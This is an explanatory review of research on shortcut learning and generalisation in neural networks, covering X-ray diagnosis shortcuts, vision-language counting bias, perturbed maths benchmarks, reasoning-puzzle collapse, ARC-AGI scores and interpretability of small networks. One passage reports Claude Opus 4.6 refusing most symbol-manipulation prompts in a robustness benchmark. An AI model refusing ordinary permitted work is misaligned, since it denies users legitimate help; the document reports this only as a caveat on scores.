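The score of 0.931 is misleading. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH's, so the hospital an X-ray came from was a strong predictor of pneumonia. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking the X-rays by hospital alone would score 0.861. A network could easily detect the hospital, since one trained to do so correctly identified it for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two institutions.

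Identifying the hospital doesn't help when all the X-rays come from the same one. The network trained on both sources scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, so its 0.815 in Indiana was no worse than either. The drop from 0.931 seems to come mostly from an inflated score on familiar sources, not from special trouble with Indiana's X-rays. The Indiana score is uncertain, though, because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

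Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected the disease very accurately from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks from similar data. The 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from journal articles and websites, while more than 112,000 X-rays without the disease came from the NIH. Any difference between the sources, such as an arrow drawn on a published image, therefore predicted the diagnosis. The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*, the team audited hundreds of slightly different networks, so the result was probably not a fluke of one training run.

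DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cues responsible. X-rays usually carry a small marker to distinguish the patient's left from right, and its style differed between the sources. When the researchers swapped the markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it, the odds the network gave for COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the patient without the disease and fell by a factor of about 280 for the patient with it. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 X-rays, also raised the odds sharply.

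They also found signs that networks can learn to use real evidence of disease in the lungs. But they estimated that this accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance, because some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. For example, the patient's position differed in a similar way in the Spanish data. Good results at a new hospital therefore don't prove that a network is relying on evidence of disease in the lungs.

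Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a richer collection of COVID-19 X-rays and still found high accuracy on familiar sources and poor accuracy on new ones. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report a drop within one institution, where a COVID-19 network scored an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients but 0.67 on a second set collected over a longer period. This drop is not clear evidence of a shortcut, because the patients or the disease may also have changed over time.

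### Dogs with five legs

In vision-language models, the misleading cue can be a well-known fact. For *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) made pictures of familiar things with one detail changed, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes, and asked models neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" A model that counts the legs should answer five, while one that recognises a dog and recalls the usual number should answer four.

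The test covered five models, among them Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. All five answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05% over seven kinds of task, and 2.12% for counting animals' legs. About three-quarters of all their answers on the altered pictures matched the familiar but wrong one. One task raised the overall average because it consisted of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, where guessing scores 50%. Without that task, the average is about 11%. People could count the animals' legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds.

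Of these perception tests, this one comes closest to the lookup reading, since "four" is a stored fact about dogs. But a model has to recognise a dog in a new picture before it can recall that fact, and the models also made mistakes when they had no stored fact to recall. In one task, the researchers drew grids in which the number of marks in each square followed a new pattern, except in one square. When models miscounted the marks in that square, more than half of their wrong answers were the number the pattern predicted. The models apparently filled in the number that fit a pattern, whether that pattern came from training or from the rest of the picture.

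Vo and colleagues also examined a small open model to find out which part of it missed the fifth leg. They trained a simple classifier on the numbers that the model's vision component computed for each picture. The classifier separated four-legged from five-legged animals with 95.3% accuracy, while the complete model scored 49.7%, about the same as guessing. They conclude that the vision component detects the extra leg and the language component overrides it. However, an image generator had added the extra legs, so the classifier may have detected traces of the editing instead, which would itself be a shortcut. A similar test with four or five plain rectangles avoids this problem. The classifier scored 99.4% on that test, but the complete model also improved, to 65.5%.

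The newest models that Vo and colleagues tested were OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4, both from 2025. Grok-4 scored 17.7% on the altered pictures, about the same as the older models. GPT-5 scored 30.7%, and it did far better at counting chess pieces (84.7%) than at counting animals' legs (4.8%). These scores don't show whether the models of late 2026 have the same weakness. Researchers were still studying the problem in May 2026, when the paper *CounterCount* examined how models' prior knowledge biases their counting.

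### Whether better training removes shortcuts

A common reply to these results is that shortcuts come from the training data and the objective rather than from pattern learning itself. If grass predicts cows and a network is trained only to predict cows, using grass meets that objective. The retraining on repainted pictures supports this reply, because the same network design learned to use texture when trained on one collection and shape when trained on another.

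Zech and colleagues provide even more direct evidence. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of their two sources, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. When 5% of the patients at each source had pneumonia, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from the original two sources. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one source as at the other, the network scored higher on new X-rays from those sources, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana because it came from a shortcut that the unequal rates had created.

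Changing the objective can help too. In adversarial training, engineers train the network on the most damaging small change to each picture, so relying on features that such a change can reverse no longer helps the network. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter a training set, keeping mainly the features on which that network relied. Other networks trained in the ordinary way on the filtered pictures were fairly robust. This is good evidence that the original data were partly responsible for the problem, but filtering is not a complete remedy because it requires a robust network first.

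More careful data collection has not always prevented shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues built a second training set in which all the X-rays, with and without COVID-19, came from the same region of Spain. They expected fewer shortcuts, but networks trained on it also did well on familiar sources and badly on new ones. The two groups of X-rays still differed in when they were taken and at which hospitals. Simpler networks, which some researchers had thought less likely to learn shortcuts, did no better.

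Simple instructions did little to correct the miscounted legs. Telling the models to rely only on what was visible raised their average accuracy over all the tasks by 1.9 percentage points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.7. Vo and colleagues also gave two models examples of normal and altered animals and a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, mostly stopped giving the familiar number but reached only 8.3% accuracy, so a bias toward that number was evidently not its only problem.

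Models trained to mark the position of each object before counting did better. Molmo-72B got 90.1% of the leg questions right when it did this. Moondream-2B, a very small model by current standards, got 74.4% right but scored zero on the patterned grids. Training a model to point at things can therefore break its reliance on a familiar number, but it doesn't help with every kind of counting.

These remedies support the reply's account of where shortcuts come from. They are less reassuring about the next system, because most of the remedies that worked depended on someone knowing which cue to remove or which skill to train. Gill Pratt's objection therefore still applies, even when the network can learn the right feature.

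Some cues are also hard to remove even when engineers know about them. A hospital can crop a marker out of an X-ray, but contrast and sharpness affect the whole image. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found that both can serve as shortcuts because they depend on the machine and its settings. They propose training separate "detective" networks to find such cues in a dataset. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* describes a network that learns from both X-rays and records of where radiologists looked. This approach doesn't require engineers to list the wrong cues in advance, but it does depend on the radiologists looking at the relevant parts of the image.

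## Tests of reasoning in language models

Because language models learn by predicting text, critics have long suspected that they answer questions by recalling similar ones. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers. *Deep Learning with Python* explains that the web has many copies of a trick question comparing one kilo of each, and that the model repeated the memorised answer regardless of the numbers.

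Researchers at Apple concluded in *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) that the reasoning of language models may be closer to "sophisticated pattern matching" than to true logical reasoning, by which they mean using logical steps to reach a novel goal. Stefan Seltz-Axmacher had used the same phrase about driverless trucks. The researchers accept that models do more than memorise words and can match fairly abstract steps, but they think models probably search for the closest examples in their training data. This view combines the lookup and interpolation readings, and it predicts that accuracy will fall as problems become less similar to familiar ones.

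### School arithmetic with changed details

The Apple team started with GSM8K, a popular collection of school maths problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They turned 100 of its test problems into templates and filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 altered problems. They also made harder versions and versions with irrelevant information. The table applies the same kinds of change to a problem invented for illustration.

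| Change | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nadia's library receives 7 boxes of 20 books and lends out 35 of the books. How many are left? | 105 |
| New name | Oskar's library receives 7 boxes of 20 books and lends out 35 of the books. How many are left? | 105 |
| New numbers | Nadia's library receives 9 boxes of 15 books and lends out 48 of the books. How many are left? | 87 |
| Extra step | Nadia's library receives 7 boxes of 20 books, lends out 35 of the books and gets 12 of those back. How many does it have now? | 117 |
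| Irrelevant clause | Nadia's library receives 7 boxes of 20 books, 12 of which have torn covers, and lends out 35 of the books. How many are left? | 105 |

The torn covers make no difference, but a solver who expects every number to matter may subtract 12 and answer 93.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models. New names affected accuracy less than new numbers did. These are the percentages of right answers for two small open models, Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-9B, and three from OpenAI:

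| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two relevant clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The second column of scores is weak evidence for the claim. GPT-4o lost almost nothing when the names and numbers changed, and o1-mini improved. Most of the other models lost a few points, which could mean that their training data included some of the original problems. But a score on 100 problems can easily be off by several points by chance, and the statistical test used by Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original scores as exact. They acknowledge that the drops are not statistically significant under the assumptions of Desi Ivanova and other critics.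 The altered problems also had slightly larger answers, though the team found that models could add numbers of that size almost perfectly.

The irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect, too large to be due to chance. Models tended to turn statements into calculations because of their wording. For example, they often multiplied when a problem mentioned a discount, regardless of its role. The surface-cue reading predicts this, since a discount in a school problem usually does call for multiplication. Seeing eight worked versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause generally didn't help the stronger models, although it helped some weaker ones considerably.

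Some of the clauses were arguably relevant. In one problem, the task is to find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The models left the donated food out of the calculation, which Mirzadeh and colleagues marked as wrong, but a person might read the question the same way. The researchers assume that a pupil who understood the maths would not be so easily misled, but they didn't test any pupils.

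### The same tests on newer models

These results are now out of date, since all the models are from 2024 or earlier. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) tested newer models on the altered problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 96.8% right, and 94.3% when the problems had an extra relevant clause. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.7% and 85.5%. Google's Gemini 3 scored 78.2% and 56.3% with its reasoning setting on high, but only 26.4% and 10.5% on the lowest setting.

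The low scores are hard to believe, because Phi-3-mini, a tiny model from 2024, got 80.7% on the same kind of problem, and Claude did better on the harder version than on the easier one. The way Ni ran or marked the test may have lowered the scores. GPT-5.4's 97% is better evidence, because a faulty set-up is more likely to lower a score than to raise it that high. But Apple published its problems in 2024, so later models may have trained on them. Ni also did not test irrelevant clauses.

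*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) surrounded the 100 problems behind Apple's templates with distracting material. The performance of GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, dropped sharply, but that of two models from 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, did not. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of much harder competition problems in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by more for openly available models. Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 52%, but largely because it refused to work on most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, so its score is weak evidence about its mathematical ability.

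Some fragility remains. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that simulated typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by an average of 14.7 percentage points when it reasoned at length before answering, and that the largest drop was in school arithmetic. Typing errors can remove information that any reader would need, so part of this loss may be unrelated to pattern matching. The weakness that Apple found in 2024 seems to have shrunk a great deal in the leading models, which would be surprising if the weakness were inherent to learning patterns.

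### The Illusion of Thinking

By 2025, companies were selling "reasoning models", which write out their working at length before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), another Apple paper, tested them on puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. A program checked every move.

The best known of these puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks the shortest solution takes

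$$2^n - 1$$

moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

On short puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-length puzzles, and the accuracy of both fell to almost zero on long ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. As they approached that point, they wrote less working, although they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them the step-by-step method for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle made no real difference.

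The comparison between puzzles bears most directly on whether the models are only pattern matching. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly but failed at an 11-move River Crossing puzzle with three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had probably seen few of them. That would fit the view that models interpolate between training examples, but the team could not check because it had no access to the training data.

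### Output limits and impossible puzzles

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the collapse came from the design of the tests. Lawsen says the AI model Claude Opus wrote most of this reply. Its clearest point was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had given models such puzzles and marked the models as failing. They dropped these cases in a revised version of their paper, but pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs.

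Lawsen also argued that long solutions run into limits on how much a model can write. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for $n$ disks takes roughly

$$10\,(2^n - 1)$$

tokens. A limit of 64,000 tokens therefore leaves room for 12 disks. As Lawsen admits, the collapse came well before this, so the limit itself can't explain it. He suggests that models stop early because they expect the answer to be too long, and cites one that wrote that it would stop for this reason. But Shojaee and colleagues found that models usually made an illegal or wrong move long before the end. With eight disks, the first mistake came at around move 40 of 255.

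A third possibility is that small errors add up. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, it completes $T$ moves with probability $p^T$. At 99% per move, it would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks but only 8% of the time with eight, which would look like a collapse even though each move is just as reliable. However, at a constant error rate, a model whose first mistake typically comes at move 40 should finish the 31 moves for five disks only about half the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always did. Its moves must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew.

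Lawsen then asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though he ran too few trials for firm figures. The models evidently knew the method, but they could have written the program from memory, since programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common on the web. Knowing the method is also different from carrying it out for 255 moves.

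Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, so that no answer had to be long. The model still failed at around eight disks, which is evidence against output length being the main cause. In River Crossing, the model could take 100 pairs across in nearly 200 moves when the boat held four people, but it had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

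The length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty, as Lawsen had argued. In River Crossing with four seats, one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the other pairs over one by one, so the solution repeats the same two moves. With three seats and five pairs, very few sequences work, and the solver has to search for one. The rerun showed that impossible puzzles had distorted the River Crossing results, and it made output limits an unlikely explanation for the Tower of Hanoi results. It used a single model from 2025 and ten attempts per puzzle, so it can't show whether today's models have the same trouble.

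Extra reasoning helps models go beyond familiar cases in some tasks. Ni tested basic operations on numbers of ordinary length and on longer ones. On the lowest reasoning setting, Gemini 3's score fell from 92.5% to 63.4% on the longer numbers. On the highest setting, it fell only from 86.4% to 85.0%.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model's parameters stay fixed while it is in use, but it can often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. If a model can learn a new task this way, it is not limited to the tasks in its training data. François Chollet argues in *Deep Learning with Python* that the model learns nothing new and only retrieves and reapplies a small program it memorised in training. On his account, a model fails when nothing in its training data corresponds directly to the task.

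*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) found that models could learn truly novel tasks from examples, which contradicts the strong form of Chollet's account. But the models struggled to overcome preferences from their training that the examples contradicted. The steel and feathers question is a similar case.

de Wynter (2026), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, examined this on a large scale, taking account of memorisation, prior training, distribution shift and the wording of prompts. He argues that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, and finds that it works well but has a limited ability to generalise to unseen tasks. As the number of examples grows, accuracy depends less on the choice of model or the style of the prompt. The models work out patterns from regularities in the prompt, and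 this makes them sensitive to a shift between the examples and the question, especially when they write out their reasoning.

Suppose a prompt contains 50 strings of letters, each marked "yes" if it has an even number of As. If all the strings are short, a model may learn a rule that works for short strings but fails for long ones. It would still have learned something, though the rule would be unreliable outside the range of the examples. De Wynter's results count against the lookup reading but give the interpolation reading a good deal of support. He also found that accuracy varied between formally similar tasks, so success on one does not reliably predict success on another.

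### Combining familiar steps

Novel problems often combine familiar steps in a new way. In *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025) tested networks on such problems using two tasks modelled on ARC, a family of puzzles that Chollet began in 2019. Three standard kinds of network and a fourth designed to represent separate objects all failed on new combinations. The researchers then built two more networks. One had a built-in preference suited to the problem and was almost perfect on one of the tasks.

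By itself, the network's high score on new combinations would suggest that it had learned reusable parts and how to combine them. But Dimitriadis and Samothrakis, who had designed its last layer to be readable, found that it had succeeded through preferences specific to the task. A high score on new combinations can therefore come from something narrower than a general rule.

*On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) describes small networks that learned simple operations on a row of coloured cells, such as shifting a pattern by three places or filling a gap. When tested on pairs of familiar operations they hadn't practised together, two versions of the network got 1% and 0.05% of rows entirely right. These experiments show that it is hard for networks to learn to combine steps from a small set of examples. They are weaker evidence about large language models, which have seen far more combinations.

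### ARC-AGI-3

The original ARC test, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids and asks the solver to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, say it is meant to measure generalisation on novel tasks, not skill at tasks that people can prepare for. For years the results seemed to support the claim that AI is only pattern matching. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the best scores stayed near 34% until early 2024, although language models had grown more than 10,000-fold. In late 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 did very well. By July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, had confirmed a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5.

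For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation replaced the grids with small interactive environments, similar to unfamiliar video games. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a player has to explore, plan, remember and work out what the goal is. People can solve all of the environments. An AI system's score depends on how efficiently it uses its actions compared with people, as well as on the share of environments it solves. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and on 3 September the foundation reported 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

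On the same day, it also reported 99.9% for the same model. The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that shows the model the state of the game and passes its moves back. The foundation's standard harness is the same for every company's model, so the foundation uses the 62.7% for comparisons. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view from earlier steps. In a long game, a model that loses track of what it has already found out will presumably waste moves. The 99.9% is a fair measure of what Astra can do with that help, but comparing it with the 0.50% from March would exaggerate the improvement.

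Even on the standard harness, the rise is very hard to reconcile with the view that models cannot solve a task without a direct equivalent in their training data. It showed within six months that the March score was not a permanent limit. That score still deserves some weight, because it shows how badly the leading models did when their developers had presumably had little chance to prepare for the format.

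Training on games similar to those in the test might explain much of the rise. Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because the foundation tests models on unpublished environments, but a company can build thousands of similar games for training. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) warns that the earlier ARC tests became open to this kind of overfitting as developers aimed their training data at them. On a smaller scale, Ouellette (2025) similarly found in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* that giving a model a little extra training on each ARC puzzle during the test worked mainly by drawing out knowledge the model already had.

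If practice on similar games explains the scores, the hidden environments were new examples of a familiar kind, like new sketches for CLIP. The interpolation reading would still hold, but as a much weaker claim than critics usually intend, because the familiar kind would be "unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover". Scores alone can't show whether this happened. It would be more informative to test a current model on a new format the day the format is released, before any developer could train for it.

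### From puzzles to perception

Success on these puzzles is little evidence of how well a system recognises what is in an image. An arithmetic problem states its numbers exactly, and every cell in an ARC grid has one definite colour. The recogniser in a car has to work out from blurred or partly hidden pixels whether there is a sign. If it misses the sign, even good reasoning will start from a false description of the road. In 2025, GPT-5 could solve hard maths problems but almost always miscounted the legs of altered animals in pictures.

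Poor performance on a reasoning test also doesn't show that a model is poor at perception. Chollet argues in his textbook that neural networks are well suited to perception and badly suited to step-by-step logic. He may be too pessimistic about logic, but a model that makes mistakes partway through the Tower of Hanoi puzzle could still be excellent at recognising road workers.

Reasoning could help a self-driving car respond to something odd that it has seen correctly, such as a worker waving it past a red light, but the time reasoning takes is a problem. In Ni's number tests, Gemini 3 used about 21 times as many tokens per question on its highest reasoning setting as on its lowest. A car at 60 miles per hour travels about 27 metres every second.

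## What inspection of trained networks has found

A test score measures how often a system is right, but not how it gets its answers. A program that adds a thousand pairs of numbers correctly may be following the rule for addition or may have stored a thousand answers. Testing it on new inputs doesn't show whether it follows the rule, because nearest-neighbour classifiers can get many of those right too. Two systems with identical scores may still give different answers to an untried input.

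A trained network is easier to examine than a brain because researchers can read and change every number in it. Its parameters stay fixed after training, but each input produces its own activations, the numbers that the network's units compute on the way to an answer. Researchers often read these with a probe, a small separate program they train to work out a fact about the input from the activations alone. The classifier that Vo and colleagues trained to detect the fifth leg was a probe. It succeeded where the complete model failed, which suggests that a network can contain a fact without using it. To test whether the network uses the fact, researchers change or delete some of the activations and check whether the output changes as expected.

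### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out in detail how a small network does modular addition, which is addition on a dial. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 7 is 4, because the hand passes 12 and starts again. Their dial had 113 positions, which gives 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add. They trained the network on 30% of these pairs and tested it on the rest. The network received each number only as a symbol, with nothing to indicate that 8 comes between 7 and 9.

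The network learned to treat each number as an angle. An hour on the clock is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 7 becomes 210. Their sum is 480 degrees, a full turn plus 120 degrees, which is 4 o'clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds by placing lengths end to end. Because angles start again after a full turn, the sum can't run past the end of the scale as it could on a slide rule.

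Inside the network, each angle takes the form of a sine and a cosine, which the network combines using a standard identity:

$$\cos(x + y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

For 9 and 7 this gives $0 \times (-0.87) - (-1) \times (-0.5) = -0.5$, which is the cosine of 120 degrees. A similar identity gives the sine.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. On the clock, the right answer, 4, scores 1, while 3 and 5 score 0.87. With 113 positions, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998. Adding up the scores from several dials that turn at different speeds makes the right answer stand out more. In the table, each hour moves the second dial's hand by 150 degrees.

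| Answer to 9 + 7 | First dial | Second dial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five dials. Its score for an answer $c$ to the sum $a + b$ was roughly

$$\sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a + b - c)\right)$$

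where $k$ is the speed of each dial and $\alpha_k$ its weight. This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. A formula can fit a network's output without describing how the network works, so the researchers also tested it by deleting parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five dials made the network clearly worse. When they removed everything except the five dials, its remaining error, which was already tiny, fell by 70%. This is strong evidence that the network really does add by rotation.

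### From stored answers to a rule

The network didn't work this way at first. Its accuracy soon reached 100% on the training sums but stayed low on unseen ones. Its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues went back to versions of the network from earlier in training, deleted the five dials they had found in the finished one, and measured how much worse each version did on its training sums. For the first 1,400 passes, the deletion made little difference because the network was relying on memorised answers. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the deletion did more and more damage because the network was gradually switching to rotation. The intact network's performance on both training and unseen sums hardly changed during this period, so test scores did not show that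 a general rule was forming.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised answers, which interfered with the general method. The training procedure included weight decay, which steadily pushes parameters towards zero. Rotation needs smaller parameters than a store of answers does, so weight decay eventually removed the store. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never learned to solve unseen sums. With more training data, performance on training and unseen sums improved together. Grokking therefore depends on the training conditions, and a network that has memorised its data won't necessarily find a rule with more training.

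Networks can also solve the same problem in different ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings led networks to learn quite different methods for modular addition. For modular multiplication, researchers at first found only a disordered pattern that seemed to use every possible frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they had analysed the network in the wrong terms, and that the network turns multiplication into addition.

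A small example shows how this is possible. On a dial with seven positions, the powers of 3, starting with $3^0$, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. Since 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, they can be multiplied by adding the exponents, which gives $3^5$, or 5 in the list. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, because 12 is one full turn of seven plus 5. A network that looks like a mess of special cases may therefore be following a rule that nobody has recognised yet.

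These networks clearly do more than look up stored answers, because their angle calculation also works for thousands of sums that were absent from the training data. But every number in those sums had appeared in other sums during training. The calculation works for new combinations of familiar symbols and can't be applied to a new symbol. If the researchers had left out every sum that included 57, the network would have had no way to learn where 57 belongs on the dials.

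### The board inside Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) studied Othello-GPT, a network trained on a more complicated task, predicting moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The training data was 20 million games of random legal moves, given only as lists of moves such as "E3", without the board or the rules. On new games, the move the network rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

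To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another copy of the network without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate rose only to 0.02%. Even if all these errors had occurred in games with the missing opening, the network would have been wrong in less than 0.1% of positions in those games. But Othello's four openings are mirror images or rotations of one another, so the missing games followed familiar patterns on a different part of the board.

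Li and colleagues then used probes to look for the board in the network's activations. The probes classified each square as empty or as holding a black or white disc. The best probes misclassified about 1.7% of squares. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe misclassified about 25.5% or more, so the probes weren't simply reconstructing the board from the list of moves by themselves.

A simpler probe, limited to weighted sums of the activations, failed on more than 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that simple probes do work if they classify pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. This is a sensible way to record the board because the same rules apply to both players. As with multiplication, the network's method was simpler than it first appeared.

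In the most informative test, Li and colleagues edited the board inside the network. They changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different state for one square, while the list of moves stayed the same. If the network used this internal board, its predictions should then fit the altered position. The test covered 1,000 positions that can occur in a game and 1,000 that cannot, and counted as mistakes both illegal moves predicted and legal moves left out. Unchanged predictions would have averaged about 2.6 or 2.7 mistakes per position. After the edits, the averages were 0.12 for the possible positions and 0.06 for the impossible ones.

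No legal game leads to the impossible positions, so they could not have been in the training data. The network could therefore identify legal moves in positions it had not trained on. But the researchers had to put those positions into the network by hand, so the test doesn't show that the network would build a correct board from an unusual input.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven language models and found that these also learned the layout of the board. A researcher who writes as jylin04 reported in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) that Othello-GPT seems to keep its board up to date using many separate rules, each for a small part of the board. An invented example is "if the last move was A4 and B4 and C4 hold discs, B4 is probably now mine". Enough rules like this can give the right board almost every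 time, even though none of them describes how Othello works.

The report was interim, and jylin04 couldn't rule out that the network had also learned a single compact method. In the comments on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, one reader suggested that a collection of local rules might be close to the best this design can do. Another wondered whether the network was at the stage before grokking. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) still describes the overall process as two steps, with the network updating its board and then using it to find legal moves. The two accounts are compatible, because a network can maintain a real model of the board with a collection of local rules.

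### Curves, wheels and cars

Vision networks are harder to inspect, because a photograph has no exact equivalent of a board position. *Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Chris Olah and colleagues in the online journal Distill, describes parts of InceptionV1, a Google network trained on ImageNet. Some of its units respond to curved edges, each at its own range of angles. The researchers tested these units on photographs and on artificial curves with various backgrounds. They also traced how earlier units that detect lines and simpler curves feed into the curve units, and then built working curve detectors by setting the parameters by hand.

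A unit in a later layer detects cars. It combines the outputs of units that detect windows, car bodies and wheels, and it responds most strongly when the windows are at the top and the wheels at the bottom. The unit therefore detects more than surface texture. But a network that detects shapes can still base its answer on other features. Geirhos and colleagues found that ImageNet networks tend to classify images by texture when texture and shape disagree.

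The car detector should respond less strongly to an overturned car, because the wheels are at the top, so such a network may fail to recognize one. That would fit the trouble that Alcorn and colleagues found with vehicles in unusual positions, though their experiment didn't examine this unit. In the next layer, InceptionV1 spreads its information about cars over several units that respond mainly to dogs. One unit can thus serve several purposes, so researchers who have found one purpose can't assume that they fully understand the unit.

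### Two generators with no pictures in common

Researchers can also look for memorisation by training the same kind of network twice on different data. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) did this with image generators in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. They used diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from pictures. A diffusion model can then create a picture by starting with pure noise and removing a little at a time.

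Researchers divided a collection of celebrity portraits into two sets with no pictures in common, trained an image generator on each, and gave both generators the same starting noise. With up to 100 portraits in each set, the generators produced near-copies of their own training pictures. With 1,000, they produced pictures that resembled a training picture but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two generators produced almost the same face, and it did not resemble the closest portraits in either training set.

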